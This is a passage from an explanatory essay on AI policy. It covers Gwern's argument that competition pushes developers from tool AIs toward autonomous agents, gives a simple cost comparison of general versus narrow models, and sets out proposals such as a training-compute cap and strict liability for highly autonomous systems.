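Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push developers away from tools. The title is figurative, and the argument concerns incentives. A tool recommends an action and waits, while an agent acts. Suppose a company's software makes 10,000 small decisions a day about stock and prices, and an employee needs 30 seconds to approve each one. That amounts to

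10,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 83 hours

of work a day, or more than ten full-time staff. A competitor that lets the software act for itself saves their wages and responds faster. The employees may not add much safety either, because someone who approves a thousand recommendations in a row is likely to stop reading them.

Gwern also argued that agents would become more capable. A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run or when to spend more time on a problem should learn more than one that passively receives examples. If so, a developer who wants only the best tool still has a reason to train an agent. The later success of language models that search the web, run code and check their own work fits this prediction fairly well.

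This is an argument about agency, and a narrow system can be an agent too, as trading software is. Breadth has a separate economic attraction, which is that many customers can share the cost of one model. Suppose a narrow tool costs *c* to build, a general model costs *F* to train, and adapting the general model to one task costs *a*. The general model is cheaper for *N* tasks if

*F* + *Na* < *Nc*, or *N* > *F* / (*c* − *a*).

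If *F* is €90 million, *c* is €200,000 and *a* is €20,000 (all invented figures), the general model is cheaper after 500 tasks. A popular model has far more uses than that. The choice is even easier for the customer, because someone else has already paid for the training. In Datta and Prahallad's credit-card experiment, the language model came fairly close to the specialised one with only a dozen labelled examples. Many small firms would accept slightly worse performance in exchange for needing so little labelled data.

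Narrow tools can still be much cheaper to run than general models, and a bank that already has thousands of records has good reason to use a narrow model that is more accurate. General models can also help engineers write and train narrow ones, which would reduce *c* and bring the world a little closer to Drexler's collection of services.

Gwern's argument also doesn't rule out developers choosing differently. Competition pushes companies towards many things that the law forbids, and a rule requiring a doctor to approve each prescription removes much of the commercial advantage of software that prescribes by itself. Aguirre accepts that voluntary restraint won't be enough. He proposes a legal limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on training (ten times the threshold in California's SB 53), a limit on the computing speed available to a running system, and strict liability for developers of systems that combine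 high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

These limits would apply to models before anyone had chosen a use for them. Rules about applications can favour narrow tools in hospitals or banks, but they don't stop a company from training a general-purpose agent and looking for customers later. A government that wanted developers to build only narrow systems would therefore need the kind of technical rules that Wang and colleagues would use only as a last resort.
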